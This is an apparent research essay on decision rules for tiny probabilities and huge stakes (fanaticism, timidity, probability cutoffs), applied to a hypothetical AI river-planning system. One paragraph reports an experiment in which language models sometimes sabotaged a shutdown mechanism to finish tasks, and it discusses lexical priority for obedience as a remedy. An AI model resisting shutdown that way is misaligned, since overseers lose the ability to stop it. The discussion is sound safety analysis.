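Every design so far has had trouble with a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 and an enormous loss. The designs are only partly at fault. Decision theorists have argued that any way of weighing small probabilities against large stakes has some consequence that most people would reject. If they are right, a better cutoff can only change which consequence a planner has to accept.

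### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

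| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 1 in 10^21 |

Each new ticket looks clearly better than the one before, but the last seems far worse than the first, because after 50,000 trades the person will almost certainly die that night.

One response is to accept that the last ticket is the best. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It holds that however small the probability of winning, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Maximizing expected value leads to this view whenever values have no upper limit, since each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

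Another response, called timidity, is to refuse one of the trades. On this view, some payoff is so good that no increase in its size can make up for a slight drop in its probability. A timid person refuses a trade that would multiply the years by ten, and she would still refuse if it multiplied them by a trillion.

The remaining response is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who does this can accept every trade and still think the first ticket is better than the last. But she would then swap the last ticket for the first and could repeat the whole series of trades, so the devil could charge her a small fee each time.

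The argument works whatever the numbers in the story are. However small a drop has to be to count as slight, a finite number of slight drops can take a probability from 1 to any positive level. So unless there is some slight drop that no increase in the payoff could make up for, a chain of improvements leads from the certain payoff to the long shot, and by transitivity the long shot is better.

The issue also comes up in theories of powerful AI systems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a process that shifts probability towards high-scoring states of the world. If scores have no upper limit, an optimiser that only had to raise the expected score could put nearly all the probability on worthless states and a tiny amount on better and better ones. The paper adds a condition to exclude this, and notes that philosophers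 disagree about whether such behaviour is a mistake.

### The same chain with losses

A cautious planner worries mostly about losses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes them in its definition of fanaticism: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

The chain starts with a project that is certain to lose a town 1 point. The next project loses 10 points with probability 0.999, and the one after that loses 100 points with probability 0.999². Each step makes the loss ten times larger and 0.1% less probable, and most people would call each project worse than the one before. By transitivity, after 50,000 steps, a chance below 1 in 10^21 of losing 10^50,000 points is worse than certainly losing 1 point, so a planner that accepts this reasoning will choose the certain loss.

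A planner that rejects it must accept at some step that a loss ten times larger is no worse because it is 0.1% less probable. Beckstead and Thomas consider this even less plausible than refusing the devil's larger prize, because it means accepting far more harm for a slightly lower probability. They also doubt that bad things matter less as they add up, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because there have been many others.

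A hard cutoff is the most abrupt form of timidity. Suppose a planner ignores any loss with a probability below 0.001. After 6,904 steps, the loss is 10^6,904 points and its probability is about 0.0010003. One step later, the loss is ten times larger and its probability is about 0.0009993. The planner would give up almost anything to avoid the first loss but not even one point to avoid the second. Lowering the cutoff to one in a million only moves this jump to step 13,808.

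Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity. For gains, it means that a prize with a probability just below the cutoff is never better than one with a probability just above it, however much their sizes differ. A planner with a cutoff is also still close to fanatical above it, since a loss with a probability of 0.0010003 counts however large it is.

### Can timidity be gentler?

A theory could be timid without a cutoff at any particular probability, for example by letting the weight of larger payoffs level off smoothly. But Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against every timid theory. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives.

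Suppose the mechanism is changed so that it saves 10,000 lives but fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. This seems much better, because it almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. A second change of the same kind makes it save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If every change was an improvement, the final version is better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory. Anyone who keeps the theory has to say which change was not an improvement.

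Uncertainty about values raises a further difficulty. A planner might find timidity convincing but still give some probability to a value hypothesis that sets no limit on how good or bad things can get. Suppose that the planner and all its hypotheses rank options by expected utility, the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome, and that the planner adopts any ranking on which all the hypotheses agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the planner's utilities are a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utilities, with every weight positive. If one hypothesis has unlimited utilities, the sum normally does too, even if that hypothesis has a weight of one in a billion, and the planner is fanatical.

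Beckstead and Thomas point out that this could equally be an argument against using expected utility for uncertainty about values. One alternative is to follow only the most probable theory. In the river example, that would mean acting on hypothesis 1 and dredging the channel. This avoids fanaticism by ignoring every tail harm.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. His stronger arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. He doesn't rest his case on the chain of offers, since someone could reply that refusing one of the trades is only a minor drawback.

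Wilkinson assumes that an outcome's value is the total across all of space and time, including whatever happened in ancient Egypt, which is the same whichever option we choose. Suppose a safe option gives a modest gain for certain and a risky one gives a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Someone who rejects fanaticism holds, in at least one such case, that the risky option is no better than the safe one, however large the possible gain. Wilkinson shows that if we add the right kind of uncertainty about Egypt to both options, the risky one becomes strictly better.

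The reason is a principle called stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version of the argument that replaces Egypt with a distant planet. In an example with numbers we have added, the safe option saves 1 life and the risky option has a 2% chance of saving 99. The number of lives on the planet depends on the same chance event that decides whether the risky option succeeds, but not on our choice.

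| | Risky option succeeds (2%) | 98 other cases (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option here | 1 | 1 in each |
| Risky option here | 99 | 0 in each |
| Lives on the planet | 0 | 1, 2, 3, up to 98 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2, 3, 4, up to 99 |
| Total with the risky option | 99 | 1, 2, 3, up to 98 |

With either option, every total from 1 to 99 lives has at least a 1% chance. The remaining 1% falls on 1 life with the safe option and on 99 lives with the risky one, so the risky option dominates. A planner that would choose the safe option if it could ignore the planet must therefore choose the risky one when it takes the planet into account. The right choice here and now then depends on how uncertain we are about remote events that our choice can't affect, which is Wilkinson's Egyptology objection.

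The Indology objection supposes that the uncertainty is about what happened in the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists still know little about, and that years of research would settle it. Under the principle Wilkinson calls Background Independence, adding one fixed outcome to both options never changes their ranking. If this principle holds, the planner would conclude after the research that the risky option is no better, whatever the archaeologists had found. Yet before the research it must rank the risky option strictly higher, so it can predict with certainty that it would change its mind. Wilkinson argues that giving up Background Independence does not help, because the ranking would then depend on what actually happened in Egypt.

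These objections need specific premises. In the table, the distant planet has no lives exactly when our gamble succeeds, which is a convenient coincidence. Wilkinson's own background is independent of the gamble, but his argument then requires that there be no limit to how bad the past might have been. If there were a limit, the risky option could produce a total lower than any the safe option could, so it would no longer dominate. The distribution he uses is so spread out that it has no average. He cites work by Tarsney arguing that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is similar enough to this distribution, at least for gambles with a chance of one in a billion or more.

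The principle that uncertainty about distant places is irrelevant also needs a restriction. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that in its general form it contradicts stochastic dominance. Suppose a game saves 2 lives if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on, and a worse game saves one life fewer in each case. Playing the better game on two planets, with the same flips for both, should then beat playing the worse game on both. But we can link the two worse games by a second coin, which picks one to save 1 life while the other saves one fewer than twice what the better game saves. Each worse game still has its original probabilities, yet the two worse games together save exactly as many lives as the two better games in every case. The principle can hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the table above,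 but we would need a reason to restrict it to them.

Fanatics also have an Indology problem. Beckstead and Thomas use fanaticism to build a gamble that is better than each of its outcomes. For any payoff, fanaticism guarantees a larger one such that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a still larger one such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A ticket that offers all these payoffs, each with its own probability, is better than any one of them. If two people hold independent tickets of this kind, the first knows in advance that, whatever her ticket pays out, she would rather have the second ticket. But before the draw the two tickets are equally good. This is very close to the inconsistency that Wilkinson finds in his opponents, so I don't think the Indology objection favours either side much.

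### Neither required nor forbidden

Rejecting fanaticism doesn't require adopting the opposite rule. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that rationality requires us to prefer some long shots to a certain good, and anti-fanaticism as the view that rationality requires the reverse. For losses, anti-fanaticism means that we must sometimes accept a tiny risk of an astronomically bad outcome to avoid a moderately bad one, however bad the astronomical one is. A third view, permissivism, imposes neither requirement.

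Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism starts from the observation that real choices rarely involve a tiny probability on its own. A voter's candidate already has some ordinary chance of winning, which the vote raises very slightly. Similarly, if other people's projects already create a 30% chance that the precious thing in the river channel will be destroyed, dredging might raise this to 30.1%. Anyone who thinks we should ignore a 0.1% chance presumably thinks we should ignore this increase too, so Tarsney states anti-fanaticism as a view about small shifts in probability in general.

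He proves that this general version conflicts with three principles: preferences should not run in a circle, an obviously better gamble should rank higher, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. The conflict is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a planner always prefers 1 extra point for certain to moving 0.1% of the probability from a poor outcome to a superb one, however good the superb one is.

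The planner begins with a million points for certain. It trades a 0.1% chance of the million for 1 certain point, which leaves a 99.9% chance of 1,000,001 points and a 0.1% chance of 1. By its own standard, this is an improvement. After 1,000 such trades it has 1,000 points for certain, and it preferred each position to the one before. But it also prefers a million points to 1,000, so its preferences are circular.

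Tarsney's result does not establish fanaticism. He derives only a weak version of it, using more contentious premises, including that a rational agent can rank every pair of options. He concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow incomplete preferences, in which a long shot is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a guaranteed good.

This describes the planner's difficulty accurately but does little to solve it. The river planner still has to dredge, do partial works or leave the river alone. If it has no preference between two of these, something else, such as a mentor, has to decide.

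*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) replies to the fanatics more directly. In Barrett's example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, but Barrett thinks funding it would plainly be a mistake. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems that fanatics share. The two tickets above are an example of a shared problem.

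Barrett and Wilkinson also disagree about how far to trust intuition. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If we tend to treat small chances as zero, our distaste for long shots may be the same error. Barrett accepts that first impressions can mislead, but says his conviction grows stronger on reflection. I think the experiments count most strongly against ignoring tail harms, since the subjects disregarded risks ten times as probable as hypothesis 3.

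Tarsney's and Barrett's views are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Barrett counts anyone who rejects fanaticism as a moderate, including a permissivist. He doesn't commit himself to one moderate theory, though he leans towards ignoring tiny probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, whatever would have happened anyway. The river planner could adopt that view and ignore the rise from 30% to 30.1%, but it would then ignore hypothesis 3 too.

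### What carries over to a worst-case rule

Most of this debate assumes that a larger payoff can make up for a lower probability at least sometimes. A worst-case rule doesn't trade the two off at all, so we have to check each premise separately. The results below are for a rule that admits every possibility with a positive probability and uses a fixed zero point.

| Premise | Does the worst-case rule satisfy it? |
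|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes, because each option gets a single score |
| A large enough prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability | No |
| A loss ten times larger is worse even if it is 0.1% less probable | Yes, at every step |
| Multiplying all values by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes |
| Adding one fixed outcome to every option leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes |
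| Stochastic dominance | Only in part: a dominating option never ranks lower, but it may tie |

The worst-case rule rejects the devil's first offer, because ten years with probability 0.999 has a worst case of nothing and the original ticket has a worst case of one year. In the chain of losses, it ranks every step as worse than the last. The rule is therefore extremely timid about gains and extremely fanatical about losses.

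Adding a cutoff makes the rule timid about losses too, but only at the cutoff. Hypothesis 4 therefore either entirely decides the river case or has no influence on it.

Wilkinson's objections have much less force against the worst-case rule. If uncertainty about Egypt is independent of our choice and the past can't have been worse than some limit, that uncertainty lowers every option's worst value by the same amount without changing their ranking. If there is no limit, every option has the same unlimited worst case and the rule can't rank them, which is a serious defect but not the inconsistency Wilkinson describes. The Harsanyi argument doesn't apply either, because the rule doesn't rank options by expected utility, but the rule still leads to fanaticism about losses.

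### Infinitely bad outcomes

Some researchers want an AI system to treat certain outcomes as worse than any amount of ordinary loss. Benavoli and colleagues argue that reliable shutdown requires this, citing an experiment in which several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. If obeying a shutdown order and completing a task are valued on the same scale, a valuable enough task can outweigh the order. They therefore propose giving obedience lexical priority, so that the robot compares options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. These values are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small amounts adds up to the large one.

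This works well when the robot knows that it has received the order and which actions would disobey it. All the obedient actions then tie on the upper scale, so the robot picks the most useful one. Problems arise when the robot is uncertain about either.

Beckstead and Thomas show that if a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff beats a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too. So a fanatic prefers any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, and with one further assumption she puts raising that probability before everything else. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a far-future civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. Each failure makes it more confident that the search is hopeless, but it is never certain, so it never stops. Wilkinson accepts a conclusion of this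 kind, and would rank a donation with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives above one that certainly saves a person from malaria.

We can score each outcome in the river case on two scales. An outcome scores −1 on the upper scale if it involves a grave wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and the lower scale counts ordinary points. The planner compares expected scores on the upper scale and uses ordinary points only to break ties.

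| Harms on the upper scale | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hypotheses 3 and 4 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0 | C |
| From hypothesis 3 only | −0.001 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie, and ordinary points decide |

In the first row, the planner leaves the river alone, and would still do so if hypothesis 4 had a probability of 10^-30. In the second row, hypothesis 3 rules out dredging at any positive probability, which is strong protection against a tail harm. With hypothesis 4 excluded, the planner would then choose partial works. But this result depends on deciding in advance that hypothesis 3 belongs on the upper scale and hypothesis 4 doesn't. If we could make that judgement reliably, an ordinary cutoff would be enough.

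Probabilities start to matter again when there are grave harms on both sides. In the earlier case, works cut the town's risk of a disastrous flood from 10% to 1%. If the flood is also on the upper scale, partial works are the better choice even with hypothesis 4 in the list, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of one infinitely bad outcome is now weighed against a one-in-ten chance of another. This assumes that all infinitely bad outcomes are equally bad.

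Ordinary benefits, however, now count only when two options tie exactly on the upper scale, and exact ties are rare because almost anything the planner does slightly changes the chance of some grave harm. An alternative that reduced the flood risk by one more part in a trillion would beat partial works even if the town lost every other benefit the works would bring. To prevent this, the designers could treat sufficiently small differences on the upper scale as ties. That would be another cutoff, below which an infinitely bad loss would count for nothing and above which it would outweigh everything else.

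## Ignoring small probabilities and the question of how to count hypotheses

The oldest cutoff of this kind applies to probabilities. Tarsney recounts that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small ones in a letter of 1714. He was thinking of the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. Each possible prize adds 1 dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. A player who ignores every prize with a probability below 0.1% has only nine prizes left and values the game at about 9 dollars.

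Bradley Monton named the policy of ignoring small probabilities Nicolausian discounting and argues that rationality requires it. Nicholas Smith argues only that rationality permits it. Monton would set small probabilities to exactly zero because a large enough prize could offset any smaller reduction. Neither settles what the small probabilities are probabilities of, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that much depends on this.

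### States, outcomes, tails and percentiles

Under state discounting, the agent ignores improbable states of the world. In the river example, the states are the value hypotheses. Under outcome discounting, the agent ignores improbable results, so it adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching the same result before comparing the total with the threshold. Under tail discounting, the agent ranks an option's possible results from worst to best and trims a fixed share of the probability from each end. In each case, the agent rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and then maximises expected value.

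Tarsney describes another version, quantile discounting, which compares two options percentile by percentile, matching worst result with worst result, median with median, and so on. If one option is better at all but a small share of percentiles, the rule ranks it higher, however much worse it is at the rest.

Three invented projects show how these rules disagree. Each brings a certain benefit of 1 point, and the threshold is 1%.

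- Project P has five separate ways of causing a loss of 1,000 points, each with a probability of 0.4%.
- Project Q is the same, except that the five losses are 1,000, 1,001, 1,002, 1,003 and 1,004 points.
- Project R is in a valley that already has a 30% chance of losing 1,000 points, and it raises that chance to 30.5%.

Ordinary expected value rejects all three. We assume that quantile discounting falls back on expected value when neither option is better almost everywhere.

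| Project | State discounting | Outcome discounting | Tail discounting | Quantile discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Q | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| R | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |

State discounting ignores each 0.4% state separately, and in project R it ignores the 0.5% state in which the project makes a difference. Outcome discounting adds the probabilities of the five equal losses in P to get 2%, but treats the five slightly different losses in Q as separate improbable outcomes. Tail discounting ignores only half of the 2% in P and Q. It rejects R because a loss with a 30% chance is not in the tail. As Tarsney points out, tail discounting is therefore as fanatical as expected value about small changes to moderate probabilities.

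In the river case at a threshold of 0.15%, state and outcome discounting both drop hypotheses 3 and 4 and recommend dredging the whole channel. Tail discounting recommends partial works, because trimming 0.15% removes all of their 0.1% chance of a grave loss but only part of the 0.2% chance from full dredging. The 0.15% quantile favoured partial works earlier for the same reason. Like the quantile, tail discounting favours them only in a narrow range, here for thresholds between about 0.1% and 0.16%.

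Quantile discounting at 0.15% gives the planner cyclic preferences. Partial works beat full dredging at only 0.1% of the percentiles, so the planner prefers dredging. No change beats partial works at only 0.1%, so the planner prefers partial works to no change. But no change beats dredging at 0.2%, which is above the threshold, so the planner compares expected values and prefers no change to dredging.

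Tarsney shows that quantile discounting always leads to a circle like this, though he adds that the circles can be very long when the threshold is tiny. This one has only three steps because of the abrupt switch to expected value. He leaves open how best to combine the two rules. If the planner also left out the most unfavourable 0.15% of percentiles when comparing dredging with no change, it would prefer dredging. That would remove this particular circle, but also the protection against hypothesis 3.

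### A catastrophe in a thousand pieces

Suppose a planner believes that a project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. It lists the catastrophe as 1,000 variants that differ in how the harm comes about, each with a probability of 0.01%. A threshold of 0.1% per hypothesis removes every variant, so the planner ignores the catastrophe. If the planner had listed it as a single hypothesis at 10%, it would have counted in full.

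Kosonen raises this problem for a donor deciding whether to fund work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others. If the donor treats each way as a separate state, she may ignore the possibility of making a difference even when the total chance of doing so is high.

The cutoffs from earlier sections handle the thousand pieces differently. In the next table, the other 90% of the probability belongs either to one harmless hypothesis or to 9,000 harmless variants of 0.01% each.

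| Cutoff | Catastrophic variants kept, one harmless hypothesis | Catastrophic variants kept, 9,000 harmless variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.1% | 0 | 0, and no harmless ones either |
| Beta rule, β = 0.95 | 501 | At least 501 |
| Alpha rule, α = 0.001 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 1,000 |

The beta rule, which Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses, never drops more than 1 − β of the probability. So when β is 0.95, a catastrophe with a total probability of 10% can't be dropped entirely, however finely the planner divides it. One of the repairs Tarsney mentions is to ignore the least probable states up to a total probability of t, which is the same rule with t = 1 − β.

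The alpha rule, which the Bayesian harm guardrail uses, does not give this protection. With α at 0.001 and 10,000 equally probable hypotheses, it keeps only about 1,000 of them, and none of those may be catastrophic. When one harmless hypothesis holds 90%, each variant would need a probability of about 0.09% to pass. The guardrail's theorem still holds, but it can require a much lower α. If the allowed chance of failure is 5%, α must be below 0.005 when the true theory has a prior probability of 10%, and below 0.000005 when the true theory is one of the thousand variants.

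A rule that covers most of the probability can still leave some places unprotected. Suppose each variant says that the catastrophe will happen in a different one of 1,000 reaches of a river. The beta rule keeps 501 variants and drops 499, so a planner could dredge the corresponding 499 reaches and run a 4.99% risk of catastrophe. The rule limits this risk to 1 − β, but if the variants are equally probable, only the tie-break determines which reaches lose protection.

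Dividing a hypothesis into variants can also determine whether the planner includes hypothesis 3 or hypothesis 4, even though the division adds no evidence. When β is 0.9985, the planner has room for only one of them. If the designers describe hypothesis 3 as ten variants, one for each kind of precious thing, each variant has a probability of 0.0001. Hypothesis 4 then ranks above them all, and the planner leaves the river alone. If the designers instead divide hypothesis 4, say by the kind of disturbance that is worst, hypothesis 3 ranks higher and the planner carries out partial works.

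An obvious fix is to merge variants that nobody has reason to distinguish. Kosonen considers the principle that two outcomes differ only if the agent prefers one to the other. This principle merges the five equal losses in project P but not the slightly unequal losses in project Q, and real catastrophes are rarely equally bad. Tail discounting avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given loss. But it needs a ranking of losses, and that ranking differs between hypotheses about values.

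### Dominance and money pumps

Project Q's losses are never smaller than project P's and mostly larger, yet outcome discounting accepts Q and rejects P. The rule therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Kosonen gives a simpler example, in which the rule ranks a ticket that pays $1 million with a probability below the threshold as equal to no ticket.

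The usual reply is to use the ignored possibilities as tiebreakers. This makes the ticket slightly better than nothing, but it doesn't help with P and Q, because the rule doesn't rank them as tied. Kosonen shows that tail discounting with tiebreakers avoids both problems.

State discounting has a different problem if we sort states by comparing two options at a time. In Kosonen's example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 2%.

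- Ticket A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing.
- Ticket B always pays $10.
- Ticket C pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1.

The agent prefers A to B because A's 2% chance counts and is worth $20. It prefers B to C because C's 1% chance doesn't count. But it also prefers C to A. Those two tickets pay the same on number 1 and different amounts on number 2, so the agent treats the numbers as separate states, ignores both, and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. If it compares all three tickets together, the cycle disappears and B comes out best, but then adding C to the options changes its choice from A to B.

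Tail discounting avoids these circles, but it makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump, a series of offers that leaves it certainly worse off than it needed to be. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the agent has a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin flip decides between winning $1 and losing $1 million. The loss has a 1% chance overall, so the agent ignores it. But if the agent reaches the coin flip, the loss will have a 50% chance, and the agent will want to avoid it.

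A trader now promises that, if the flip becomes due, she will let the agent skip it and get nothing. The agent predicts that it would accept, so its ticket now gives a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. It ranks this below the original gamble, so it pays a small fee for a ticket that commits it to the flip. It could have had the same gamble for free by refusing the trader's offer later.

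An agent could escape by making a plan and sticking to it, a policy called resolute choice. Kosonen rejects this defence because the agent would then have to go through with the flip. The same reasoning would commit it to accepting a near-certain loss of any size rather than nothing.

The more worrying version for a cautious planner concerns evidence. Suppose the only hypotheses are 1 and 3, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the choice is between full dredging and no change, and tail discounting trims 0.15%. A free survey has a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm, after which hypothesis 3 would have a probability of 50% and the planner would stop. Dredging at once scores 10, because the planner trims away hypothesis 3. Surveying first scores about 9.995, because it carries a small chance of giving up the benefit, so the planner would turn down a free survey that could reveal the precious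 thing.

### Many small risks

A planner that ignores a 0.1% risk on one river will presumably ignore it on the next. If it dredges 1,000 rivers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing something precious, it has about a 63% chance of destroying at least one such thing. Tarsney connects this with the circle of preferences he derives from anti-fanaticism.

Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that an agent should judge similar choices together and stop ignoring a risk when its total probability passes the threshold. Kosonen extends this to choices by different agents. In one of her examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes, though the systems together would probably have stopped it. She suggests each operator should consider whether the group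 has a real chance of making a difference.

Kosonen adds that judging choices together matters only when the small chances are at least partly independent. If a vast number of people each pay the same stranger who claims magical powers, the chance that any of them gets the promised reward stays tiny, because all the rewards depend on whether he has the powers.

Judging 1,000 such decisions together separates hypotheses 3 and 4, which no threshold on a single decision could do. Hypothesis 3 is about what happens to lie in one channel, so the chance that it is true of at least one river grows to 63% across 1,000 rivers. Hypothesis 4 is a single claim about all rivers, so its probability stays at 0.1%. A planner that applies a 1% threshold to the 1,000 decisions together therefore counts hypothesis 3 but ignores hypothesis 4. It then carries out partial works on every river, because the expected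 loss from dredging everywhere outweighs the extra benefit.

The result is attractive, but it requires many similar rivers. A harm that can happen only once never accumulates in this way. The planner also has to decide which choices are similar enough to group. If it groups decisions about rivers, meadows, ferries and 1,000 other matters, each with its own improbable prohibition, the chance that at least one prohibition is right could also reach 63%. The planner would then have to take far-fetched prohibitions seriously as a group, without knowing which to obey.

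Small risks can also add up across people. Some regulators ask whether any individual's risk of dying from a particular source exceeds about one in a million. Suppose a policy will kill one person out of ten million, chosen at random. Each person's risk is one in ten million, so the policy passes the test even though someone is certain to die. The reply about judging choices together doesn't cover this case, since there is only one choice. A regulator could apply the threshold to the chance that anyone dies, but with a large enough population almost any activity would then fail.

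### Where the threshold comes from

Kosonen lists three thresholds that defenders of the idea have proposed.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within 24 hours |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die on a given day than a man of 37 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

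The largest of these is about 200 billion times the smallest. All three are below 0.1%, so none of them would remove hypothesis 3 or 4 from the river planner's list, and making no change would still have the highest expected value.

Monton thinks that the threshold is subjective and that each person may choose their own. Kosonen finds this reasonable for someone deciding about her own life, but less reasonable for the ethical question of which options are better. Letting the planner pick its own threshold would be hard to defend because its choice affects everyone in the valley, and the residents might well pick different thresholds.

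Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no threshold belongs in a theory of how people ought to decide. ("De minimis" is the usual term in risk regulation for a risk small enough to ignore.) They think a threshold will either recommend ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information and reasoning power. The beta rule, for example, is hard to use because the agent must rank all the hypotheses by probability before ignoring any of them.

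*Why De Minimis?* (2007) is more sympathetic but limits what a threshold can do. It argues that only the limited rationality of policymakers could justify such cutoffs, and that it is unclear which cutoffs this would justify. On this view, a threshold is a way to save effort. That is a decent reason for a system with millions of hypotheses to drop some of them, but the river planner has four. (Someone might also round a probability down because the estimate is unreliable, a separate argument that comes up with rules that depend on the stakes.)

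### Far-fetched instead of improbable

Some philosophers think that improbability is the wrong thing to measure. Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith mentioned above) keeps the idea of a threshold but ranks possibilities by how abnormal they would be, which means, roughly, how much they would call for an explanation. If a particular ticket wins a fair lottery with a million tickets, that needs no explanation, but a locked safe that turns out to be empty does, even if the empty safe was more probable. His *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends this account against objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson.

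Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* starts from two cases. In one, a shifty man offers to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension if you give him your pocket change. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and will release it if you give him your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. We can suppose that both offers have the same expected value. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man and pay the warlord, and he expects many people to agree. A probability threshold can't justify these choices, since success is extremely improbable in both cases.

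His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, while interdimensional magic would overturn it. He therefore measures how much an event would force an agent to change its best model of the world, and gives the most weight to changes in the laws of nature. Getting ten heads in a row is improbable but requires no change to the model.

Kaczmarek finds that distance alone can't determine which possibilities an agent may ignore. An agent may be torn between two theories of physics, each of which makes the other's predictions look bizarre. If a device built in a garage would destroy the world on one theory and do nothing on the other, it would be absurd to ignore the danger because it is bizarre on the second theory. Averaging the distances can also fail. In his example, an agent has 49% confidence in each of two models and 2% in a third, and the averages allow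 it to ignore everything except the event that the 2% model predicts.

He therefore brings probability back in. His final definition counts an event as outlandish if it happens only in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of its confidence. Using the combined share matters for the division problem, because splitting an outlandish possibility into 1,000 variants, or merging them again, leaves the total unchanged. The definition still has a threshold, but it now applies to models of the world instead of single events.

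Martin Smith's criterion also withstands division, but for a different reason. A group of events is only as abnormal as its most normal member, so dividing a catastrophe can't make it abnormal if it wasn't already. But this also means that many abnormal risks never add up to one that counts, even if their total probability is large. Critics have objected to this, and Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory, especially its notion of maximal risk, partly avoids the objection.

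Kaczmarek's criterion gives the right result for hypothesis 3. Rivers sometimes contain rare species or old graves that nobody has recorded, so finding one would surprise the residents without overturning their beliefs about the world. Like snow in Los Angeles, it is improbable but ordinary. Martin Smith's criterion might let the planner ignore this hypothesis if several surveys had found nothing, though we want the planner to take it into account. Kaczmarek reads Smith as allowing an agent to ignore the chance of snow, and a precious thing in the channel that several surveys had missed would, like snow, call for an explanation.

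Hypothesis 4 is harder to classify. A world in which any disturbance of a river is an immense wrong could have the same physics, history and rivers as ours. If we judge outlandishness only by how much a hypothesis would change our model of the facts, hypothesis 4 changes nothing, so the planner can't dismiss it as outlandish. Kaczmarek's definition was designed for magic spells, not moral claims. Martin Smith's definition has a similar gap, because it is unclear what it would mean for a moral claim to be abnormal when, if true, it has been true all along.

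We could extend Kaczmarek's idea to a model of what people value. Hypothesis 4 would then count as outlandish, because accepting it would mean that almost everyone who ever built a bridge or a harbour was gravely mistaken about values. Hypothesis 3 would not, since people already care about rare species and graves. This separates the two hypotheses as most readers would want, without comparing their probabilities or stakes.

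But the test also makes prevailing opinion the standard, so it is most likely to fail when nearly everyone is wrong. In a society that took slavery for granted, the claim that slavery was an immense wrong would have overturned the prevailing model of values just as thoroughly, and a planner using this test could have ignored it.

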